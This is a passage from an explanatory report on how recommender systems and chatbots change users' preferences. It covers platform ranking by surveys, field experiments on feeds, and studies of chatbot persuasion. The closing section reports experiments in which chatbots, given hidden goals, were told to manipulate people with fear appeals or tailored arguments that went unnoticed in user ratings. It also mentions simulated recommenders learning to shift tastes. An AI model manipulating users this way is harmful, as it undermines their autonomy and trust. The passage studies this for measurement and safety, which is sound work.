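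The result is less drastic in the earlier single-user model from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), where a suitable rule can keep drift below a chosen bound while the user still clicks at a moderate rate.

The later version adds neighbours, whose average opinion replaces the user's own current opinion in the formula. With the same weights, if everyone starts at −1 and all the others keep clicking on content at 1, someone who never clicks still settles at about −0.78, because her neighbours pass on some of the platform's influence. The platform earns a point per click and so benefits more from passive users, but in a simulation with 99 passive users and one reactive user, its overall click rate barely changed.

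### Limits on the platform's side

The three goals affect clicks differently, although the models are too different for an exact comparison.

| Goal | Method | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | The recommender balances a random mix of items | Users like the items less than the closest match |
| Less harm | The recommender favours items unlike harmful ones | More clicks than the fixed-preference policy in the film test |
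| Bounded drift | The user clicks less as she drifts | From a moderate click rate to none, depending on the rule |

Control engineers have recently studied how a platform could itself restrain drift. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) uses an objective that rewards recommendations for matching users' opinions, as a proxy for engagement. The objective penalizes polarization, the strength of the recommendations, and the distance between users' opinions and where they would settle without recommendations, which serves as a form of natural-shift baseline.

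The weights must satisfy a condition for the design to be reliably stable. In the simplest case, where each weight is the same for all users and topics, it is

D + P > E² / 4X,

where D is the weight on drift, P on polarization, E on engagement and X on the strength of recommendations. If D, P and X are all 1, E must stay below about 2.8. With a much larger engagement weight, opinions can grow without bound, or there may be no best policy at all because a more extreme one always scores better. The condition gives designers a warning that a few simulated runs might miss.

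This design penalizes drift but doesn't cap it. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), by the same two researchers, cites a 2024 design by Sprenger and colleagues that uses constrained model predictive control, a method that replans at each step within set limits. The 2026 paper also addresses the practical problem that the best policy may require everyone's opinions to choose one person's recommendations. Policies can use less information, but they don't perform as well.

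*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates a simpler remedy, in which the platform occasionally shows people content that differs from their opinions. This weakens the feedback between opinions and recommendations, but the platform has to balance it against engagement.

### If the equation is wrong

Dean and Morgenstern also cite evidence that users quickly get bored of highly similar recommendations, which is the opposite of what their equation predicts. A crude way to model boredom is to reverse the sign of the update, so that recommending an item to someone who likes it makes them like it less.

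Under this reversal, the 36/64 mix would drive the reader's preferences away from where they started instead of keeping them stable. If η is 0.1, a small deviation from her initial preferences shrinks by about 6% per step on average under the original rule, but grows by about 7% per step under the reversed one. The harm-reducing policy could backfire in a similar way if people who tired of gentle films turned to violent ones.

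Even the equations that include attraction differ in what happens after recommendations stop. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the user keeps her changed preferences forever, whereas in the other models her inherent tastes or initial opinion pull her back. Dean and Morgenstern also let every recommendation influence the user, while Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that only the ones she clicks on affect her directly.

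None of these three groups fitted its equation to records of how real people's preferences changed. Dean and Morgenstern ask how one might estimate such dynamics, and Chee and colleagues leave repulsion and other alternatives open. Curmei and colleagues (2022) connect equations of this kind to known psychological effects, such as hedonic adaptation, the tendency to return to a baseline after a temporary change, which Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite in support of their model. But knowing that an effect exists doesn't tell us how strong it is on a particular platform, or whether it outweighs boredom there. Kalra's results from India are even consistent with a model in which preferences stay fixed, in which case the harm penalty would again change nothing.

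Experiments could rule out some of these equations. A platform could show a random group of users more of one topic for a month and then stop. If their interest in the topic fell back, that would count against Dean and Morgenstern's equation. If interest had changed as much among users who ignored the extra items as among those who clicked, that would count against the assumption that only clicks matter. However, users who ignore items may differ in other ways from those who click.

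## How platforms rank by surveyed satisfaction and long-term value

Companies that run recommenders have their own reasons to look beyond clicks, because people may abandon a feed they regret scrolling through. They publicly describe asking some users what they thought of a recommendation, or rewarding recommendations that seem likely to bring people back. These methods mostly don't predict how a policy will change users' tastes.

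### From a survey to a ranking score

A platform usually shows a one-question survey to a small sample of viewers, then trains a model on the answers to predict how any user would answer about any video. It combines this prediction with predicted clicks, likes and watch time in the score that orders the feed.

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical score as a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where each s is a predicted behaviour and each w is a weight that engineers tune. The paper lists Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou among the companies that use such hand-designed formulas.

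The choice of weights can matter a lot. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between people who know each other. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that this scheme gave a like 1 point and a significant comment 30. Because such points are based on behaviour, an angry argument can score as highly as a friendly chat.

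The table shows how a survey term can change the order of two posts, using invented predictions for one viewer.

| Prediction | Weight | Celebrity feud | Bicycle repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| She watches to the end | 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| She likes it | 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| She would call it worth her time | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| **Score without the survey term** | | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| **Score with the survey term** | | 0.95 | 0.985 |

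The feud leads by 0.19 on behaviour, and the repair video leads by 0.45 on the predicted answer. The repair video therefore ranks first whenever the survey weight is above 0.19 / 0.45, or about 0.42.

### YouTube's valued watch time

YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, after learning that people clicked on many videos they didn't watch. Views immediately fell by 20%. According to a spokeswoman quoted in Fortune (2019), the company changed the system again in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauges partly through viewer surveys.

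In its 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube says that surveyed viewers give a video one to five stars, and that only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". A model predicts ratings for everyone else, and engineers check its predictions against survey answers kept out of its training.

The post also acknowledges that some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, which YouTube doesn't want to recommend. Human evaluators therefore judge videos for accuracy and potential harm, a model extends their judgements to the whole site, and YouTube demotes videos that do badly. This process overrules the viewer's own answer with a judgement about welfare. It covers particular kinds of content, so it wouldn't detect that someone's taste in comedy had narrowed.

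Wu and colleagues describe a later YouTube system that replaces the hand-designed formula. It estimates a video's "lift", which is how much more reward the platform can expect from a viewer if she clicks on the video than if she leaves the page. The main reward is her satisfaction with what she watches. The system then ranks videos by

click chance / (click chance + leaving chance) × lift.

Suppose video A has a lift of 4, and a viewer who reaches it has a 10% chance of clicking on it and a 10% chance of leaving. Its score is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Video B has a lift of 3, and the chances are 6% and 2%, so its score is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. B ranks first despite its lower lift and lower chance of a click, because viewers who reach it are less likely to leave.

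YouTube launched the system on its watch page, and later on its home page and Shorts. The first version raised the company's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and accounting for users who leave raised it by another 0.66%. The system trains on what users did over the past few days, so it gives little direct credit for a change of taste whose benefits take months to appear.

YouTube's weights may also differ between people and devices. According to the trade news site PPC Land, YouTube's Todd Beaupré said time spent may matter more on a television, while a like may be more informative on a phone.

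### Meta's search for the right question

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which users of the company's short-video feed rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. Meta weights the ratings to correct for differences between users who respond and those who don't, then trains a small model to predict the ratings. It now uses the predictions as one input to the final ranking formula.

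The model classifies 71.5% of answers correctly, compared with 59.5% for the rule it replaced. When it predicts a good match, it is right 63% of the time. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

The model uses the main ranking system's behaviour predictions as inputs, so it can learn that people who watch a certain kind of video to the end often say it didn't interest them. But for someone who never answers a survey, it relies on the answers of people who behave like her. If she regrets watching videos that they enjoy, the model will probably overestimate her satisfaction.

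In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Meta also tested whether answers to three survey questions helped predict who would return to an unnamed social media platform the next day. They collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question. Without any survey answers, their model was right 78.0% of the time. Asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time left accuracy at 78.0%, and asking whether it matched her interests raised it only to 78.2%. Asking how likely she was to return for more posts like it raised accuracy to 83.0%.

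They therefore built the third question into the ranking. A post gets a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a "likely" answer is above 0.76. If the chance is below 0.38, the post loses points in proportion to the shortfall. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose very slightly and negative feedback fell.

A company that chooses survey questions because they predict return visits undermines part of the reason for asking people. Once the model had data on a person's behaviour, her judgement of whether a video was worth her time did not improve the prediction of return visits. That judgement could still matter to her, but a company that selects questions by their effect on retention would have little reason to keep asking for it.

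### Kuaishou's sparse answers and constrained training

Surveys produce far less data than clicks. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views, and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. Kuaishou therefore gets less than one answer per 10,000 views.

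Kuaishou trains a separate part of its network on the survey answers alone, because clicks would outweigh the answers if engineers mixed the two kinds of data. During training, Kuaishou uses this part to adjust how the main ranker orders videos. The final score has no separate survey term, because the answers have already influenced the ranker.

In a seven-day test on two parts of the service, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about half a percent on both. Kuaishou has since deployed the system. The questionnaire appears only after someone watches seven seconds or half of a video, so it misses people who swipe away at once. Bakhshi and colleagues included skipped videos in their samples.

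*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier Kuaishou method that used no survey. The method aimed to maximize total watch time while keeping responses such as likes, follows and shares above set minimums. The researchers first trained a policy to maximize those responses, then trained a second to maximize watch time without straying far from the first. Compared with the platform's default model, the second policy raised watch time by 0.38% and shares by 3.4%, but lowered comments by 0.6%. Cai and colleagues reported that the method was in full use.

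This method's constraints protect sharing and downloading but don't limit how far users' tastes may shift. In principle, the same technique could keep a policy close to one that designers trust not to cause unwanted shifts, if they had such a policy.

### Long-term rewards at Netflix and Spotify

*Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes retention, meaning that members keep subscribing, as a "north star" that is impractical to optimize alone. Netflix instead uses a proxy reward calculated from responses such as plays, completed shows and thumbs-up ratings. Because a member may take weeks to finish a series, a model predicts the missing responses, and the ranker trains on those predictions in the meantime.

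A better-trained ranker can score higher on the proxy reward without making members any more satisfied. When an A/B test shows this, Netflix's engineers may revise the reward formula and try again. This helps them bring the proxy closer to their measures of long-term satisfaction, but those measures could also rise because members' tastes have changed.

Netflix's newer work has the same aim. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker built on a large language model, which takes a member's viewing history as text. Netflix weights its training with several reward signals to favour long-term satisfaction and business goals. The new ranker beat the production ranker in a large A/B test, and the researchers call it a first step.

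Spotify has gone further in rewarding lasting effects on users. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system in which one model predicts whether a listener will briefly try an item, and another predicts how strong a listening habit she will form with it. The hypothesis is that recommendations increase long-term satisfaction by helping people form such habits. Rewarding new habits is close to rewarding changes in people, though people can form a habit without changing what they value.

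### Why engagement and wants come apart

The two-system model of Kleinberg and colleagues explains why a platform might need surveys even if nobody's preferences changed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) builds on this model. In its version, a reflective self decides whether to start a session, and an impulsive self decides how long it lasts.

Suppose a user's impulsive self stops watching with probability 0.1 after each celebrity clip and 0.25 after each repair video. Her sessions then last ten clips or four repair videos on average. If her reflective self values a session of clips at 1 and a session of repair videos at 3, she is better off with the repair videos. But a platform that maximizes the number of videos she watches will show her clips.

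She can resist by sometimes refusing to start a session of clips. If she accepts clips with probability f and always accepts repair videos, the platform gets 10f views each time it offers clips and 4 each time it offers repair videos. It has a reason to switch to repair videos only if f is below 0.4, so she has to refuse clips more than 60% of the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up a session that she values at 1.

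Shirali shows that this strategy is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead. Other users end up serving the platform's objective. An extra button can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to plan, even if pressing it takes a little effort and brings no direct benefit, because it lets them show dislike without ending the session. Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that Facebook planned to use a "Not Interested" button in this way.

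In this model, a survey helps if the reflective self answers it. Return visits are more informative than session length, because the reflective self decides whether to start a session. That argument is weaker for people who open an app out of habit.

### Inferring value from several signals

Platforms can also estimate what people value without a survey. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) treats value as a hidden variable and a user's responses to a post as imperfect evidence of it. Clicks and likes alone aren't enough to determine how strongly each response is linked to value, so the method needs an "anchor", a response whose meaning is clearer. On Twitter, the anchor was a user choosing to see a kind of post less often.

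A simplified example shows how an anchor helps. Suppose people never choose this option for posts they value, and choose it for 1% of the posts they don't. If they choose it for 0.4% of the posts they click on but don't "like", then 0.4 / 1, or 40%, of those posts are unwanted. If they choose it for 0.05% of the posts they share, only 5% of those are unwanted. The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to use the option for any unwanted post, whatever else they did with it. If people who share unwanted posts rarely use the option, the method will overestimate the value of sharing.

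### Answers from people the system has changed

None of these measures shows whether a platform has changed what someone wants. Suppose the viewer in the first example sees almost nothing but celebrity feud videos for a year and comes to love them. The chance that she would call the feud video worth her time rises from 0.30 to 0.80, and the chance for the repair video falls from 0.75 to 0.40. If the other predictions stay the same, the feud video now scores 1.20 and the repair video 0.81. The survey term used to put the repair video first, but it now increases the feud video's lead.

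People answer surveys with the preferences they have at the time. YouTube's total of satisfaction over later watches therefore closely resembles real-time reward, which favoured converting Bob to conspiracy theories. Retention has the same defect, since a converted Bob might return every day. An anchor wouldn't help either, because he wouldn't tell the platform to show him fewer conspiracy videos.

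A model that predicts the answer to one survey about one video may have little incentive to change people, because it isn't rewarded for later answers. But companies also choose between versions of their systems by comparing satisfaction and retention in A/B tests. This selection resembles the outer loop that increased drift in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. Tests that last one or two weeks would mostly favor versions that change people quickly, although slower changes could build up over many launches.

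A defender of surveys can reply that surveys still detect regret. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and wishes he hadn't can say so, but a ranking based on watch time alone wouldn't reflect his regret. Surveys can also detect preference shifts that make people miserable. Derek, who hated his life as a poet, would have given it low ratings, and training on those ratings would have discouraged the assistant from shifting his preferences.

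This reply is a good argument for using surveys, but surveys still miss any change that people are happy with afterwards, whether it is a pupil's new love of mathematics or a man's new belief in conspiracies.

### What a survey would need to detect a shift

Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a two-week experiment can't establish long-run value for users, and they suggest tracking people's intentions over time. Detecting an induced preference shift would also require a control group.

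A platform could randomly assign new users to its planned ranking or to a baseline ranking, and survey them when they join and again six months later. Both groups should rate the same topics, whether or not those topics appear in their feeds. If people rate only what they have just watched, a higher average could simply mean that the ranking chose better videos. The results might look like this, with invented averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

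| Group and question | On joining | After six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned ranking: interest in celebrity feuds | 2.0 | 3.1 | +1.1 |
| Baseline ranking: interest in celebrity feuds | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| Planned ranking: satisfaction with the app | 3.8 | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| Baseline ranking: satisfaction with the app | 3.8 | 4.0 | +0.2 |

The estimated induced shift is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 points, measured against the baseline ranking. The groups' answers to the satisfaction question do not differ, so a company that asked only that question would miss the shift.

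The number of people required is manageable for a large platform. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, about 1,600 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points. If 2% of people answer the first survey and half of those answer the second, the platform would need to invite about 160,000 people per group. By comparison, Meta's test of its interest model involved more than 10 million users.

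Keeping people in the study would be harder. Those who leave the platform may have changed differently from those who stay, so researchers would have to contact them outside the app. People may also start to use the scale differently. After months of lurid headlines, a viewer might call her interest in them "moderate" when she would once have called the same interest "strong". Researchers could check for this by asking everyone to rate the interests of the same few fictional people in both surveys.

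To help judge whether a shift of 0.7 points is welcome, the first survey could also ask people how they would like their interests to develop.

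## Field experiments on ranking by stated preference instead of engagement

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter showed people with what those people said they wanted to see (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 regular users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, reporting what emotions each tweet expressed and caused, whether they wanted to see more like it, and, if it was political, how it made them feel about each side.

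### Three versions of a Twitter feed

The researchers used the last answer to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. The table shows how far each feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Engagement feed | Stated-preference feed |
|---|---|---|
| Author seems angry | +0.47 | +0.11 |
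| Tweet is hostile to the author's political opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 | +0.44 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 | +0.79 |

The last two figures for the stated-preference feed are necessarily high, because the researchers sorted the tweets by those same answers. The result for the engagement feed is more informative. People liked its tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and liked its political tweets less.

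Ranking by stated preference made the feed calmer but more one-sided, with fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the engagement feed. Readers' views of the other side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

Changing how ties were broken fixed much of this. Users had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied, and the researchers had ordered tied tweets at random. When they put the less hostile tweet first, hostility fell to 0.25 standard deviations below its level in the chronological feed, and people wanted the tweets just as much. A platform could therefore reduce hostility without overriding anyone's answers, at least where users want several posts equally.

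The researchers assembled the third feed afterwards from about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Nobody used this feed, so the audit can't show how much time people would have spent on it. The audit also didn't measure attitudes before and after, so it can't show whether a tweet that momentarily made someone think worse of the other side still affected their view a week later.

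### Losses that reverse

Companies have run longer experiments on live feeds, but have published few of them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, and adds the public evidence its authors could find, much of it from leaked documents.

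| Change to the feed | Time | Effect on use | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: semi-chronological | 10 days | Time spent down 3% and still falling | No, leaked document |
| Facebook: semi-chronological | 3 months in 2020 | Time spent down 20% | Partly, published study run with Meta |
| Instagram: semi-chronological | 3 months in 2020 | Time spent down 10% | Partly, same study |
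| Twitter: chronological | Group set up in 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day | Partly, published paper on company data |
| Facebook: fewer quality terms | 1 month | Posts seen up about 0.4% | No, leaked document |
| Facebook: fewer quality terms | 2 years | Overall activity down | No, account in a book |
| YouTube: "trashy" videos demoted | 3 weeks | Watch time down 0.5% | No, company account in a book |
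| YouTube: "trashy" videos demoted | 3 months | Watch time above the comparison group | No, same account |

Quality terms score the content itself, regardless of the viewer. A penalty for clickbait is one example. When Facebook and YouTube tested quality terms, the early effect on usage was the opposite of the later one. Facebook users who had the quality terms removed saw slightly more posts in the first month but were less active after two years. When YouTube added quality terms, watch time fell for a few weeks before it rose. A two-week test would have led either company to decide against using them.

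Chronological feeds show no such recovery. Several platforms told the workshop that users in long-running chronological groups still spent less time months or years later. But a chronological feed removes other parts of the ranking along with engagement predictions. In the 2020 study, it raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably in part because the usual ranking also filters for quality. The lost time is therefore a poor guide to how much a carefully designed alternative would reduce time spent.

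The evidence on surveys is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues state in their abstract that asking users what they want to see can increase retention. In the body of the paper, they support this with reports from several platforms that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, and say they know of no clear public evidence. Meta and Kuaishou have since published tests in which survey-based ranking slightly increased use, but the tests with a reported length lasted only one or two weeks.

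A leaked Facebook document suggests that using surveys to rank posts can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Changing what people think or feel seems much harder. According to the workshop paper, ranking changes usually move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

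### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Researchers can change a live social media feed without the platform's permission. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, explains how a browser extension captures the posts a site is about to display, rescores them and shows them in a new order.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US presidential election. The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension on a desktop browser for at least a week. Each person was randomly assigned one of the new rankings or the platform's own. Participants answered surveys when they joined, just before the election and just before the inauguration in January. By the last survey, the two "bridging" rankings had been running for about four months and the others for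 about three.

All five supplemented engagement with judgements about the content, mostly made by language models, and none asked individual users what they wanted to see. Diverse Approval came closest to stated preference. It used a model to predict whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging, but the researchers didn't systematically check those predictions against real people.

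In the table, polarization means affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Experience is an index of recent good and bad experiences on the platforms. Both are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results with p < 0.05.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarization | Experience | Minutes per day on Facebook | Minutes per day on X |
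|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised compassionate, curious or reasoned posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Swapped political posts for ideologically surprising ones | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Swapped political posts for ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
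| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, from an average of about 40, although this change was significant only at the 10% level. Trust in other people rose slightly. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

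The estimated fall in polarization is only a little over twice its standard error, and it would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the ten main outcomes the researchers registered in advance. The evidence that people's experiences got worse is stronger, because that index fell by 0.038 standard deviations, about three times its standard error. Still, all five estimates for polarization are in the same direction, which would be somewhat surprising if none of the rankings had any effect.

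The trial measured participants' attitudes towards people before and during treatment, but not whether they came to want different posts. A ranking could have changed either without changing the other. For example, it could have made someone kinder to Republicans without changing which posts she wanted. The closest measure of what participants wanted was an occasional question in the feed about how interested they were in politics. The answers showed no significant effect, but few people responded.

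### Other trials on live feeds

Stray and colleagues compare their result with a 2025 experiment in *Science* by Piccardi and colleagues, who used a browser extension to move polarizing posts lower in X feeds. After ten days, the gap in warmth between the parties had narrowed by 2.1 points. The two estimates are close, but a ten-day experiment can't show whether the change in attitude lasts.

Experiments that only switched people to a chronological feed found no effect on affective polarization. They include the 2020 study on Facebook and Instagram and a 2026 study of X in *Nature* by Gauthier and colleagues, who did find some effects on political opinions. The extension trials may have had different results because they targeted hostile or constructive content directly, whereas a chronological feed contains whatever people post.

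*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) mainly reports how respectful, trustworthy and interesting comments seemed to readers, which shows satisfaction with the content and not a change in the reader. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their own feeds by any of 78 values, such as wisdom or usefulness. This is much closer to ranking by stated preference than anything in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Recording people's settings over several months would also show whether their chosen values change.

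### What random assignment leaves out

Random assignment provides the baseline that was hard to establish in the simulations. The control group shows how similar people change under the platform's usual ranking over the same months, with the same election and news, so researchers don't have to assume a choice model or an equation for how preferences change.

Because the control group was still using the platform, the 0.027 is the effect of replacing one ranking with another. It does not measure how the same people would feel without social media. Participants had also used these sites before the trial began, so the trial may underestimate any hostility that years of engagement ranking had already caused.

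Even a trial this long may miss slow changes. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured a settled effect, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. But that experience is mostly about how people use a platform, and attitudes may take longer to settle. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms suggests that even use can take longer. Stray and colleagues also didn't survey people after the extension was gone, so the trial can't show whether people would have changed back.

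The trial could also easily have missed small effects. I roughly calculate from the published standard errors that it had about a 60% chance of detecting an average effect as small as the one it found. A single ranking's effect would have to be about 0.05 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is as large as the effects the workshop participants usually see. The rankings without asterisks may therefore work about as well as the ones with them.

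Assigning individual users to a ranking also misses effects that spread between friends, because most of a user's friends are outside the trial. Stray and colleagues expect polarization to fall more if a whole platform switched, partly because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. This is plausible, but creators might also learn to write posts that a classifier rates as constructive even though they aren't. A platform could test this by switching whole regions or groups of connected users at once and comparing them with others that keep the old ranking.

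### Comparing the costs in engagement

Stray and colleagues report that, across all five rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.20 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. These figures are almost identical to the paper's separate estimates for the two bridging rankings, whereas a simple average of all five would be 0.29 fewer minutes on Facebook and 0.13 more on X. It is therefore safer to read the reported figures as results for the bridging rankings.

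Participants spent little time on these sites in a desktop browser, so the changes are proportionally larger than they sound. Relative to the averages in the paper, time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. Across the three sites, it fell by about 2%. The extension couldn't record phone use, so participants may have shifted some of their Facebook time to their phones.

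The 7% loss is well below the 20% that Facebook lost with a semi-chronological feed in 2020, possibly in part because the extension mostly reordered posts the platform had already selected for engagement. A company that used the same scores to choose from its entire catalogue might lose more, or might find better posts and lose less.

The gain on X led Stray and colleagues to argue that platforms don't always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. The result is evidence against the assumption that X's ranking already maximizes time spent. But the researchers can't tell whether users enjoyed the extra minutes, and companies may care more about return visits or advertising than about minutes. Diverse Approval cut time on X by about a sixth, so well-meant rankings don't always increase time spent.

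These percentages can't be compared with the 30% loss in engagement in Carroll and colleagues' simulation of a preference-shift penalty. They defined engagement as how much users valued the items they picked. The simulated users always picked something, so the number of clicks would not have fallen.

The 30% drop also depends on where the scale starts. Item values ran from −1 to 1, and adding 1 to each would leave every choice the same, because the choice model uses only differences in value. If the published totals cover ten picks, as the simulated logs did, engagement would then fall from 17.49 to 15.28, or about 13%. A percentage of minutes doesn't have this problem, because minutes have a true zero.

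The simulation also differs from the field trials in its comparison policy, which had learned to shift users' tastes. The field trials compared new rankings with whatever the platforms were already running, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the platforms' engagement, if any, comes from shifting tastes. To measure how many minutes of engagement a penalty would lose, a platform would have to train a ranker with the penalty and run it alongside its current one.

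## Experiments and usage records on how chatbots change beliefs and values

Penalizing preference shifts requires a way to measure them. This is easier with chatbots than with feeds in one respect, because researchers can question people just before and after a conversation and control what the chatbot does in between. But most of these experiments measure beliefs, moods or choices, which can change while a person's preferences stay the same.

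### Reported values

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values directly in an experiment with 200 US adults. Participants wrote advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where one's partner is happy. After each dilemma, they rated from 1 to 6 how well descriptions of people with different values fit them. The main score, personal focus, is the weight they gave to independence and success minus the weight given to tradition, security and other people.

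For the second dilemma only, 150 of them talked to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten minutes. The models were instructed to help people think without recommending anything, and the prompt named no values. The other 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the dilemma and was based on answers from the same three models.

Personal focus rose more in the chatbot groups than in the reading group, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. The effects were moderate, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. The increases came mainly from values related to success and status. Participants rated concern for others almost as high as before, but its relative importance fell because they rated other values higher.

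The conversations also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, so the design can't separate the effect of the chatbot's replies from the effect of the extra time people spent thinking.

### Beliefs and the choices that follow

In other experiments, researchers assign the chatbot a side to argue. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100 about a public policy, an investment or a choice between two invented food supplements. They then either discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turned over information cards that favoured one side.

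The model always had a hidden goal. The "steered" version was also instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, while the "unsteered" version was instructed not to deceive anyone. The table shows where the two versions differed significantly from the cards.

| Topic | Opinion grew stronger | Opinion switched sides | Agreed to act, such as by signing a petition | Gave up bonus money |
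|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both higher | Both higher | Both higher | No clear difference |
| Investment | Both higher, steered most | Both higher | No clear difference | Both higher |
| Health | Unsteered lower | Steered higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two, so a shift measured in one country may poorly predict the shift in another.

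These outcomes are hard to turn into a penalty because they count how many people switched sides without recording how far each person moved. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a switch and a move from 5 to 45 doesn't, even though the larger move would usually matter more for a penalty.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) studied a decision with no right answer. The researchers asked 240 US investors to rank three anonymized drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. They had assigned the model a ranking to argue for, regardless of the participant's view. For half the participants, the model tied its arguments to their job, age, income and values. For the other half, it used the same evidence and sequence of arguments without those details.

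When the chatbot used tailored arguments, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Tailored arguments also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the model's ranking. But participants rated the chatbot about the same with or without them on quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability, two kinds of trust and willingness to use the AI again. Matching the chatbot's style to a participant's personality had no reliable effect on decisions.

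A developer who relied on those ratings would have missed the extra influence. Participants noticed some of it but evidently still followed the advice. They rated the AI's influence on them at 5.20 out of 7 with tailored arguments and 4.46 without.

It's less clear that anyone's preferences changed. A person who learns that a stock suits her plans for retirement may rank it higher because she knows more about how to get what she already wanted. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and tailoring made no detectable difference to those ratings. Whether there was a shift, and how large it was, therefore depends on which question is used to measure it.

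### Mood, attachment and wanting more

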